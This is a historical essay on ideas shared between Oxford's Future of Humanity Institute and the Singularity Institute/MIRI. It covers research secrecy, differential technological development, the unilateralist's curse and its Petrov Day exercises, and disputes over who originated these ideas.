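Bostrom himself reported one of the main objections to secrecy, which came from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz. Kantrowitz argued that access to secrets gives people status and power, so they have selfish reasons to call information dangerous. He also thought that a country with an open policy would end up stronger, even militarily, at least in peacetime. An organisation that withholds its research can also hide, intentionally or not, that the research is poor.

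Soares acknowledged much of this. He expected MIRI to receive less useful criticism from outside, to have more trouble finding and judging new researchers, and to struggle to show donors that its work deserved support. He thought these drawbacks would be substantial and said they were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. In a comment on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Ben Pace called closed-by-default research a very bad strategy for outreach and for building a field. MIRI answered that plenty of others were already doing outreach, so it should concentrate on research.

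By December 2020 MIRI had raised about $6.4 million for the year, so secrecy had not driven its donors away. But most outsiders could not assess the work those donors had paid for. Soares could not say why the main project had failed, but he thought the cause might be mistakes by MIRI's staff, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. If the theory was flawed, outside researchers might have noticed earlier.

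In MIRI's defence, it announced the failure itself, which an organisation trying to hide weak work would have been reluctant to do. Soares also said that readers of MIRI's earlier papers often deeply misunderstood why it had written them, so publishing more might have brought little useful criticism. However, this judgement was about past readers and came from the group whose work was in question.

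The best argument for withholding a result is that it is easier to reverse than publication, because a group can release the result later but cannot make everyone forget it once it is published. In the meantime, though, other researchers cannot build on the result and may waste effort rediscovering it. Withholding may also fail, since one person can publish what everyone else has agreed to keep secret.

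Showing the work to a few trusted outsiders would reduce the danger of unnoticed mistakes, and Soares wanted to keep the option of sharing results with selected groups. But the outsiders must be willing to disagree and have enough evidence to check the work. Lewis and colleagues discussed an example from 2013, when American researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence because no existing antitoxin appeared to work against it, but this made it harder for other laboratories to check their claim. Later tests found that an existing antitoxin did work.

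## Differential technological development in the Singularity Institute's strategy

A laboratory that keeps a discovery secret cannot stop another from making it. Bostrom considered this problem in his 2002 paper, seven years before he wrote about information hazards. He proposed that people who cannot prevent a dangerous technology should try to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protection comes before the threat. SI already followed a version of this policy under a different name.

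### Why bans leak

Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. How much this matters depends on the damage a single violation can do. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer is useful even if some factories cheat, because each violation does little harm. But a single release of robots that can copy themselves in the wild might kill everyone, so a ban that stopped 99 per cent of developers could still fail.

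He concluded that people have more power over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over their order. He thought they should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had offensive weapons. In biotechnology, he wanted more research into vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and as much delay as possible in the development of biological weapons.

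Bostrom regarded advances that help attackers and defenders equally as neutral for security, unless "countries we identify as responsible" made them. In that case he considered them an advantage, because they increased "our technological superiority over our potential enemies". But the other side can reason the same way, and then both sides have a motive to race.

He also favoured technologies, such as surveillance, that might reduce many dangers at once. Surveillance would make regulations easier to enforce, but he acknowledged in his later note on singletons that it could also help a bad singleton stay in power for ever.

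### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would reduce other risks. It could advise on policy, and it could speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences against them. Having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

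Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 20 per cent risk of extinction. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both dangers, and its chance is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 80 per cent. But if hurrying to build superintelligence doubles its risk to 40 per cent, the chance falls to 60 per cent, which is worse than if nanotechnology had come first.

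Bostrom mentioned one possible exception, which would apply if it were important to reach superintelligence by copying human minds onto computers ("uploading") rather than by building AI. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so people who preferred that route would have a reason to want nanotechnology early.

### Yudkowsky's case for building AI first

Yudkowsky had been making a similar argument to the Extropians, in more extreme terms. In early 2001 he wrote that he thought he knew how to build a Friendly AI, but that every scenario he could see for nanotechnology ended in a short war. He calculated humanity's chance of survival by multiplying three probabilities: that AI comes first, that Friendly AI is possible, and that the first group to create AI succeeds in making it friendly. By this formula, humanity has no chance if nanotechnology comes first.

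The policy section of *Creating Friendly AI* is more careful. Yudkowsky still believed that AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but he called this "logically beside the point". He argued instead that success with AI would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the risk from AI. For example, a Friendly AI working in nanotechnology would gladly design defences and refuse to design weapons.

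He also expected delay to make AI itself more dangerous. More powerful computers let researchers substitute brute force for understanding when they build an AI, but making it friendly takes as much understanding as before. Delay would therefore help careless groups more than careful ones, and with enough computing power somebody might even create an AI by accident. If computing power became that plentiful, he thought humanity might survive ten leading AI projects but not a hundred, because any project that skipped the work on friendliness would finish first.

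This part of the argument depends on what people do with the extra time. Yudkowsky was probably right that faster computers would not produce a theory of friendliness, but more years of research might. He later said he realised in 2002 that he needed that time.

He then considered three policies. He rejected regulation because legislators would choose rules that sounded plausible, and because no court could check whether a project had understood the problem. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write well-organised code. Those who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked well organised. He rejected Bill Joy's proposal to relinquish dangerous technologies because it assumed that humanity could act as one. A partial ban would leave AI to countries that didn't comply, then to smaller groups, and eventually to "a lone hacker in a basement".

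He recommended a policy of "selective support", which meant choosing the technology one likes and trying to accelerate it. This policy does not need a minimum amount of political power to start working. He described it as essentially the strategy of SI, which had started a Friendly AI project and was trying to persuade other projects to adopt its ideas.

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called SI's neglect of the political process "a fundamental error". Yudkowsky did have difficulty writing an enforceable definition of friendliness, but that does not rule out simpler rules, such as a requirement to report large projects. Selective support also has a weakness, since it can help a careful project but cannot stop a careless one from finishing first.

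### What both men owed to Drexler

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) contains most of the reasoning about nanotechnology that Bostrom and Yudkowsky used. Drexler argued that dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than systems that could stop them, "just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system". Even a well-prepared world would therefore go through a period of danger. He wanted whoever led the field to use that period to build "active shields", swarms of tiny machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators.

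To gain time, he proposed several ways to delay misuse. The leaders could give the public machines that made only harmless products, which would remove much of the incentive to develop unrestricted ones. Researchers could use sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone tried to open them. The leaders could also destroy the records of how they had built their first machines. He warned that these measures would only delay independent development, and that stopping it indefinitely would require policing on a totalitarian scale.

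Drexler also made an early version of the argument that AI could shorten the dangerous period. If automated engineers worked a million times faster than people, he reasoned, one year of their work would give the defenders a million years' worth of engineering. He rejected local bans because he thought they would hand the lead to a more repressive state, a reason Yudkowsky later repeated.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the field, traces fears of runaway machines to writers of the 1910s, but names Drexler's book as the first discussion of safeguards for molecular-scale replicators. Drexler's Foresight Institute kept raising the question of timing. In a scenario in its *Policy and Prospects*, a secretive Japanese project leads to an arms race among powers that are formally at peace, and military planners find that "Defenses seem possible in principle, but not in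 time."

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both had direct links to Foresight. Bostrom spoke at its April 2001 gathering and used Drexler's term "active shield" in his paper. At a Foresight gathering in May 2000, SI's founders had discussed starting an institute. Yudkowsky cited Foresight's safety guidelines for nanotechnology as an example of rules that inspectors could check, unlike a law requiring friendliness.

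### Who said what first

The Extropians discussed the order of AI and nanotechnology well before Bostrom named his principle. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, a thread from August 1999, one member expected the American government to confiscate the first working nanotechnology, leading to a dictatorship or a war. On 15 March 2000, Yudkowsky told someone who hoped to prevent such a war that this was hopeless in the long run. He suggested holding it off for at least a couple of years after nanocomputers were invented, and developing those computers as fast as possible so that he could build an AI. His advice already combined delaying one use of a technology with speeding up another.

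That July, in a thread called "No nanotech before AI", Yudkowsky considered whether the economy might produce a safer sequence by itself. If the first nanotechnology products cost thousands or millions of dollars per gram, people would use them only to make computers. The price might then fall by a factor of ten each year, so the dangerous uses would arrive gradually.

Yudkowsky's "selective support" also predates any surviving statement of Bostrom's principle. The table of contents that Yudkowsky posted on 18 April 2001, two days before Foresight's gathering began, lists it by that name after regulation and relinquishment, and also includes a comparison of Friendly AI with other technologies. A passage on computing power in the surviving text of the policy section gives the current date as "Mar 2001", which suggests that he had written much of the section by then. On 30 April he told the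 mailing list that AI should come before nanotechnology because success with AI would help more with nanotechnology than the reverse. Bostrom may have made the same point in his talk the week before, but he had not yet posted his paper.

Bostrom probably knew Yudkowsky's version, since he cited the April draft elsewhere in his paper. The two ideas differ, although SI later treated "selective support" as an earlier name for Bostrom's. Yudkowsky recommended accelerating the technology one prefers and opposed attempts to suppress the others. Bostrom made slowing dangerous technologies half of his principle and accepted the use of force in extreme cases. He also applied it to technology in general, whereas Yudkowsky was mainly defending SI's own project. SI therefore did not need Bostrom's idea for its original strategy, though it later adopted his term.

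### SI's strategy in 2011 and 2012

By 2011 SI had long since given up trying to build AI as fast as possible, and it applied the principle of differential technological development within AI research. The question was now whether work on safety would advance faster than work on the capabilities of AI systems. SI's first strategic plan, published that year, committed it to clarifying and working on the open problems of Friendly AI.

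Muehlhauser's "So You Want to Save the World", posted on LessWrong around the beginning of 2012, listed research questions for people who wanted to reduce the risk from AI. One question was which kinds of differential technological development to encourage, and how. SI had adopted Bostrom's term by then, but it no longer claimed to know the right order for developing every technology.

Muehlhauser also asked whether researchers could safely develop uploads without their work leading to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's mechanisms without copying a particular person's mind. Someone who funds brain scanning because uploads seem safer may end up helping to produce an AI that nobody understands.

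Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the principle in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012). They proposed "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. For AI, this meant solving the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety before anyone could build a superhuman machine. Later work on the subject, such as *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project*, took the term from their paper.

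The change from "technological" to "intellectual" suited SI, because much of what it thought was missing was not technology. The missing work included mathematical proofs about how a machine can keep its goals while rewriting itself, and a partly philosophical account of which goals the machine should have.

The new wording also made it clearer that the principle did not itself favour early AI. In 2001 and 2002, Yudkowsky and Bostrom wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, whereas in 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted AI safety to come before AI capability. Someone could consistently hold both views by wanting safe AI before nanotechnology. But the sooner they expect nanotechnology, the more reason they have to hurry AI development.

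SI's spending broadly followed this reasoning. The institute supported research on decision theory and the mathematics of AI goals, and sought out AI researchers and influential people who might affect the order of development. It also helped launch a separate organisation to teach rational thinking, which is closer to intellectual progress than to technology.

SI withheld some research for the same reason. Between 2005 and 2007, Yudkowsky worked at various times with three mathematically trained collaborators on technical problems in Friendly AI. According to SI in 2012, they published almost none of this work, partly because SI did not want to speed up general AI without matching progress in safety. This decision followed the reasoning behind the principle, but SI did not attribute that reasoning to Bostrom. The clearest link between his term and a policy is still MIRI's 2018 explanation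 of its secrecy.

### When the order is hard to control

In practice, one discovery often serves both attack and defence. Bostrom's own paper gives the example of the Australian mousepox experiment. Researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for controlling mice made a virus that killed half of even the vaccinated animals. They had not intended to make a weapon or defeat a vaccine. A funder who looked only at the purpose of the work would have seen little to worry about.

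The principle is still useful because technologies differ in how much they favour attack or defence. A protective mask is of little use as a weapon, and a method for making a virus more lethal has few defensive uses. But the principle gives less guidance in fields such as basic AI research, where nobody can tell what a discovery will be good for.

It is also hard to predict which technology will come first. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes an early forecast in which Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. His most realistic estimate was a nanotechnology war before 2015 and the takeoff of a self-improving AI in 2020. He gave this as his reason for not being "picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept". The war did not happen, and nobody has built the general-purpose molecular assemblers he feared. If SI had rushed an AI into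 existence, it would have taken a grave risk to escape a danger much further away than it thought.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished "state risks" from "step risks." A state risk grows with the time people spend in a dangerous condition, such as being exposed to asteroids. A step risk comes from a particular transition, such as creating the first superintelligence. Hurrying reduces exposure to state risks, but it can make a step more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare. The strength of his 2002 case for early superintelligence therefore depends on how large and close the other dangers are, and on how much safer preparation would make the transition.

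Work on safety can also speed up capability. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly as a step towards making them safer. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success attracted enormous investment. Paul Christiano, who led the original work, argued in 2023 that it had helped safety research and had probably accelerated AI only modestly, because others would soon have found similar methods. He was judging his own work, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

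SI had a similar experience with its annual Singularity Summit, which it ran partly to spread awareness of the risk. DeepMind's founders met the investor Peter Thiel through the 2010 summit, and he became one of their first backers. One of the founders, Shane Legg, took the risk seriously, so the meeting may have given a leading project more careful leaders than it would otherwise have had. But it also helped to start a laboratory that greatly advanced AI's capabilities.

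A defender of the principle can accept all this and still argue that work which brings dangerous AI forward by a month may be worth doing if it advances safety by a year. But researchers have no reliable way to measure either effect, and those who enjoy the work have an incentive to make estimates that favor it.

### From vaccines to defensive accelerationism

FHI researchers later developed the idea for governments and funders. In *Differential Technology Development*, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), including Sandberg, argued that officials should consider how technologies affect one another's risks instead of assessing each separately. They distinguished between safety technologies, which make a particular risky technology less harmful; defensive technologies, which protect society against it; and substitutes, which provide similar benefits with less risk. For example, a filter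 on a coal plant's chimney is a safety technology, a sea wall defends against the effects of the plant's emissions, and a solar farm is a substitute.

This is more useful to funders than Bostrom's vaccine example. Substitutes reduce demand for the dangerous technology, so they are especially helpful where people would evade a ban. They help less with general AI, because its developers want the same broad abilities that make it dangerous.

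Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, presented a popular version of the idea in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He called it "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. The name is a response to "effective accelerationism", a movement that favours rapid technological progress with few restrictions. Buterin wanted to speed up technologies such as better ventilation against airborne disease, secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true.

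Buterin was more suspicious of central authority than Bostrom had been in 2002. He preferred defences that people could adopt without obeying a world authority, and worried that a powerful body created to control AI might itself become dangerous. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, however, he accepted that defensive technology might not be ready in time. If legal liability for AI proved too weak, he favoured developing a way to cut worldwide computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. This would need international enforcement, so his programme does not entirely avoid the problem of bans being evaded.

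In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied the same reasoning to the order in which different uses of AI arrive. They proposed speeding up tools, such as those for forecasting, negotiation and safety research, that could help people deal with the dangers of more advanced systems. Their proposal revives part of Bostrom's hope that AI could advise on policy and strengthen defences, but it does not require a superintelligence first. Bostrom's 2026 advice, to move quickly and then be ready to pause, is about the order of stages within a single project.

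## The unilateralist's curse

Slowing down a dangerous technology works only if everyone who could build it holds back, and a secret lasts only until someone who knows it publishes it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas, another Oxford philosopher, showed that when any member of a group can act alone like this, the group will act too often, even if its members are unselfish and their judgement is unbiased. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

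"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery might help other people prepare defences, or it might help someone make a weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The paper also describes a real case. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

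### The model

Suppose N people can each carry out a project that affects everyone. Its true value is V, which is negative if the project does more harm than good. Nobody knows V. Each person makes an estimate, equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, one person holds back with probability F(−V). The probability that at least one person acts is therefore

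P = 1 − F(−V)<sup>N</sup>.

Suppose a harmful project has a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating it are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each person will act only if their error is greater than +1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. With five people, the chance that at least one acts is 58 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. Bostrom and his colleagues also imagined twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. If their errors followed the same distribution, the chance that at least one would go ahead with a project worth −1 would be 97 per cent.

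The unilateralist's curse resembles what economists call the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and therefore tends to overpay. Bidders seek their own gain, whereas everyone in Bostrom's model wants what is best for all, but in both cases the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome. As a group grows, its average estimate usually becomes more accurate because individual errors cancel out, but its highest estimate becomes less accurate because the group is more likely to include someone who greatly overestimates.

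These percentages depend on the errors being independent. If ten people all rely on the same mistaken report, they will tend to make the same decision, so the chance that someone acts will be closer to the figure for one person. Experts read the same papers and talk to one another, so the curse is probably weaker among them than the model implies.

The advantage of letting anyone act is that a good project is less likely to be rejected. If the project's true value is +1, one person working alone will wrongly reject it 16 per cent of the time, but the chance that five people all reject it is one in 10,000.

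### When anyone can veto

If a project needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic person decides whether it goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues illustrated this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the dead promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr stays in the underworld. They also mentioned the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many vetoes serve national interests, but some may reflect honest disagreement about what is best for everyone.

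The same mathematics applies, with the signs reversed, when each member of a group can block a project. If five people can each block a project worth +1, it goes ahead only when all five estimates are positive, which happens 42 per cent of the time. A research group that gave every member a veto to prevent rash publication would therefore leave many worthwhile papers unpublished.

### The principle of conformity

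Bostrom and his colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity" for people acting for the common good who could each start or block a project alone. Under this principle, each person should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. Despite its name, the principle does not always require following the majority. They described several ways to apply it.

The simplest remedy is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But they may not know who the others are, and the discussion may spread information that some of them want to keep secret. They may also still disagree at the end.

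People can also correct for the curse without talking to each other. A sensible bidder offers less than her own estimate, because she will win only if everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, someone considering acting alone should ask what the project is probably worth if she is the most optimistic person in the group.

Bostrom and his colleagues calculated how cautious this should make people. They assumed that a project's value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each person in a group of two should then act only if their own estimate of the value is above 0.54, and each person in a group of four only if it is above 1. With four people, using a threshold of 1 instead of 0 reduces the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. It also reduces the chance that a project worth +1 goes ahead from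 almost 100 per cent to 94 per cent.

In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2012) showed that this kind of restraint can be stable. If identical people who cannot communicate all follow the best shared strategy, none can improve the result by departing from it alone. He had reasoned similarly about bets in the Sleeping Beauty problem. To calculate the strategy, people would have to guess how many others could act and how reliable everyone's judgement was. Bostrom and his colleagues accepted that this calculation would often be infeasible.

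A group can also leave the decision to someone else. Its members can keep their own beliefs as long as they obey the result, a policy the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because the outcome would no longer depend on the most optimistic estimate. More practical options are to follow existing laws and customs or to hold a vote. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to this until guidelines were agreed at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. People who cannot hold a vote can imagine how one would go and follow that result.

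The table shows how five people would do under different rules, with the same errors as before.

| Who decides | Chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | 99.99% |
| One person chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

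Voting does almost as well as averaging the estimates, and people only have to say yes or no. But it is often unclear who should vote. If only those able to carry out a project can vote, the result may favour action, because some people who thought the project harmful will never have acquired the means to do it. Millions of people affected by it may also have no say. Yet when the decision is whether to publish a dangerous discovery, outsiders can't judge the danger without learning what the discovery is. Bostrom and his colleagues left these questions open.

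### How late the idea reached SI

The unilateralist's curse was the last of the seven ideas to appear, and it came too late to have much effect on SI before SI became MIRI in January 2013. Armstrong's 2012 report described the main paper as still in preparation. Sandberg discussed it on the successor to the Extropians list on 27 December of that year. FHI dated the working paper 2013, and the journal *Social Epistemology* published the final version online in January 2016.

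The Singularity Institute (SI) was changing its strategy at the time, but it gave other reasons. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced a "major transition" after 12 years spent largely on building a movement. Singularity University had acquired SI's annual summit, and a separate organisation had taken over SI's work on rationality training.

SI had a related idea of its own. Yudkowsky warned in 2001 against having too many leading AI projects because he was worried about careless ones, whereas Bostrom's model shows that adding projects is dangerous even if all of them are careful. MIRI's later policy of private research would help against the curse, because a single enthusiastic researcher could no longer publish by default. However, the reasons Soares gave for the policy do not depend on Bostrom's argument.

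*Unilateralist*, Sandberg's (2012) message to the list, turned the model into ranked advice. People should decide jointly if they can. If they can't talk, they should work out what a rational agent would do, and if that is too complicated, they should pick one person at random to decide. As a last resort, they should defer to a real or imagined consensus. Sandberg disliked this conclusion because he would rather be "striking out gloriously individually", but he enjoyed the fact that his own paper had led him to it.

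### Petrov Day

LessWrong's users turned the idea into a yearly exercise. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw warnings of an American missile attack and reported them as a false alarm. In 2007 Yudkowsky proposed celebrating the date. In 2019 Ben Pace, one of the site's administrators, explicitly connected the date with Bostrom's curse. He sent 125 users codes that could take down LessWrong's front page for a day, and asked them not to use the codes.

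*Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019) reports that 102 logged-in users pressed the button and 18 of them submitted a code. No valid code was entered, and none of the 18 had received a real one. The organisers hoped to build "a real tradition of not taking unilateralist action". A commenter objected that the exercise did not test the curse, because pressing the button did only harm and would bring public shame. The curse applies when an action has benefits as well as harms, so that well-meaning people can disagree about whether to take it. The commenter suggested that the site should give $10,000 to charity if someone used a code, and keep that person's name secret.

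One participant, Jeff Kaufman, had already created a dilemma of this kind by offering his code to anyone who would donate an extra $1,672 to the Against Malaria Foundation. Other users disagreed about the price at which the trade would be worthwhile. One was unsure about anything between $500 and $20,000, and another thought it was very unlikely to be worth it below $10,000. Kaufman could have acted alone, but he withdrew the offer after two other people with codes objected.

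Another user thought people were wrongly learning from the exercise that they should never act alone. He argued that they should be willing to act alone when the action still looks good after they have allowed for the curse. His view is closer to what Bostrom and his colleagues had recommended.

In 2020 the organisers gave codes to 270 users, and this time the front page went down. According to the comments on *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (2020), someone using the name "petrov_day_admin_account" told one code holder that the site would go down unless at least five selected users entered their codes within 30 minutes. He entered his about seven minutes later. He was tricked, whereas the unilateralist's curse involves honest disagreement about costs and benefits, but adding people who can act alone raises the risk in both cases. If each code holder had a 1 per cent chance of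 using the code for any reason, the chance that at least one would use it was 72 per cent with 125 people and 93 per cent with 270.

The following year LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum each gave 100 people codes that could take down the other site. Nobody used the codes, but in *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021) the organisers called the exercise a failure because they had not found 200 people who wanted to take part. They accepted the criticism that they had designed the ritual unilaterally and imposed it on the community. According to *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (2024), they later gave the previous year's "first unilateralist" one hour to design the next exercise, which became a game of social deception.

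Petrov is an awkward hero for a ceremony about not acting alone, because he broke the rules and trusted his own judgement over the warning system. Some users replied that he acted alone only with respect to his commanders, since nearly everyone on Earth would have agreed with him. Whether he acted alone depends on who belongs to the group, and the same question makes it hard to decide who should vote.

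### Releasing AI models

In 2019 Pace also applied the curse to the release of AI models. That February, OpenAI had withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. About six months later, other developers who disagreed about the danger released similarly powerful versions, and OpenAI published the full model itself in November. Pace did not think the other developers' releases were catastrophic, but he worried that people would have the same kind of honest disagreement about much more dangerous systems.

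The case resembles Bostrom's model because one developer can undo everyone else's restraint, and nobody can recall an AI system once other people have copied it. But AI companies also compete for money and prestige, whereas Bostrom's agents care only about the common good. A company that expects to profit from a release may go ahead even if it knows it is probably too optimistic about the risks. Learning about the curse may help a careful researcher, but restraining such a company would require binding rules.

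### Dissenters who are right

The obvious objection to the principle of conformity is that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that their principle could seem to require Galileo to obey the Church and stop promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, an implication they called "embarrassing for our argumentation". The 2016 version omits Galileo but keeps the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the study presumably thought it should stay secret, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against leaking it.

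Bostrom and his colleagues replied that people may remember the dissenters who were right and forget those who did harm. They added that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the American public, who might have wanted him to release the papers. Even if acting alone has done more good than harm so far, this may be because most people were too deferential and the curse happened to offset that. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so they may need less encouragement to act alone than they did in Galileo's time.

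The last reply also shows that the principle would do harm if people are still too deferential, because removing the curse would leave only the bias towards inaction. In 2013 Bostrom and colleagues compared this to putting a new boot on the left foot and leaving an old moccasin on the right. They also worried that the principle might help groups that are already powerful. For example, the members of a criminal cartel might think they serve the common good, but society is better off if any one of them can break it up.

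In the LessWrong post *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, Hornbein (2020) argued that people are still too deferential. They feel loyal to their group, dissenters risk punishment or lost promotions, and better ways of doing things remain hard to find. He thought that acting alone does far more good than harm in most areas, and that anyone who wants to stop a particular action should explain the harm it would do. *Against Multilateralism* (2019) cites the right to walk across other people's land in many Scandinavian countries as an everyday example of a freedom that works well without permission.

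Hornbein's challenge is a good test of how people use the idea in arguments. The curse gives a reason to lower one's estimate of a project, but it does not show that it is harmful. How far to lower the estimate also depends on how often projects in the field turn out well. Bostrom's thresholds assume that good and bad projects are equally common, so people should be less cautious in a field where most new ideas turn out well.

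One commenter on Hornbein's post pointed out that a majority may be less informative than it looks. If 90 per cent of a population take their opinions from the same guru, their votes carry little more information than the guru's opinion alone. The commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". A norm that discouraged people from voicing unpopular opinions would make the group's decisions worse by removing the independent judgement that makes voting useful.

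Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the model but argued that existing institutions often deal with the curse already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should send it for further testing even if it may have side effects, because later trials are meant to find them. An economy also benefits from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think are worthless. He thought people should worry about the curse mainly where such checks are missing, as with very rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He gave future AI as an example of all three, but explicitly excluded the AI of 2016.

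## Whether the Oxford influence is undercounted

The unilateralist's curse is clearly an Oxford idea, since Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas were all at the university when they wrote about it. Most of the other six ideas are harder to attribute. People close to the events have described the relationship between Oxford and SI in four ways. Some treat Yudkowsky as the founder of the field and the source of its main ideas, while former members of FHI say their institute supplied the concepts. Others trace both institutes to the 1990s transhumanist mailing lists, and still others describe a long exchange in which each learned from the other.

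### Yudkowsky as the founder

SI began work five years before FHI. In a biographical note in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), MIRI calls Yudkowsky, SI's best-known researcher, "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement". Jaan Tallinn, a supporter, credited SI with pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky wrote in January 2006 that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite" on the subject.

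Muehlhauser made a more detailed case in 2012, listing nine problems that *Creating Friendly AI* had tackled in 2001 and that academics working on machine ethics had mostly left alone. They included AI that radically improves itself, the relation between a machine's final goals and the means it adopts, and "wireheading", in which a machine tampers with its own reward. Eric Drexler said at the time that SI had begun to fill in one of the greatest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future.

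Bostrom's own references support this view, because he pointed readers to Yudkowsky, a researcher at SI, for the argument that AI might be dangerous. In 2002 he cited Yudkowsky's draft for further analysis of badly programmed superintelligence. In 2009, as FHI's director, he wrote in *The Future of Humanity* that superintelligent machines might determine humanity's future, "and whether we shall have one". His only reference for that sentence was Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

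Yudkowsky's work predates FHI, but others had written about the dangers of machine intelligence before him. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that machines able to design better machines would cause an "explosion", which might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence. Muehlhauser named more than thirty earlier works that Yudkowsky could have cited in 2001 but did not.

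Yudkowsky has a stronger claim to starting a research programme on the goals of self-improving machines than to discovering the danger. Even that claim has little bearing on the seven ideas, because the founder of a field can still borrow much of its vocabulary. He anticipated part of differential technological development with his "selective support", but he took the term "existential risk" from Bostrom.

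### FHI as the source of the concepts

In FHI's final report, Sandberg writes that a striking number of basic concepts "originally invented at FHI" have become almost commonplace in discussions of humanity's future. His examples include all of the seven ideas except anthropic reasoning. Bostrom writes on his website that FHI "helped incubate" AI safety research, effective altruism, and the existential-risk and rationalist communities. The subtitle of Ough's article on FHI's closure describes it as the centre "that brought us the concept of existential risk".

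FHI was more cautious in its closing statement, saying it had been "involved in the germination" of a wide range of ideas, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*. Its examples include existential risk, information hazards and the unilateralist's curse, but none of the other four.

Taken literally, Sandberg's claim is wrong, and his own report contradicts it. He calls *Astronomical Waste* a "pre-FHI" paper and says that Bostrom was working on observer selection effects before the institute opened. A footnote dates differential technological development to 2002. Sandberg similarly writes that Drexler pioneered "exploratory engineering" at FHI, using known physics to work out what future machines could do. But Drexler joined FHI in 2011, 25 years after he published *Engines of Creation*.

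Sandberg may have meant "by people who worked at FHI" when he wrote "at FHI". He called his piece an epitaph and acknowledged that its survey of FHI's research might "look like claiming credit". He added that for many topics FHI was not the only early actor, and that many of its associates had done "the lion's share of field building".

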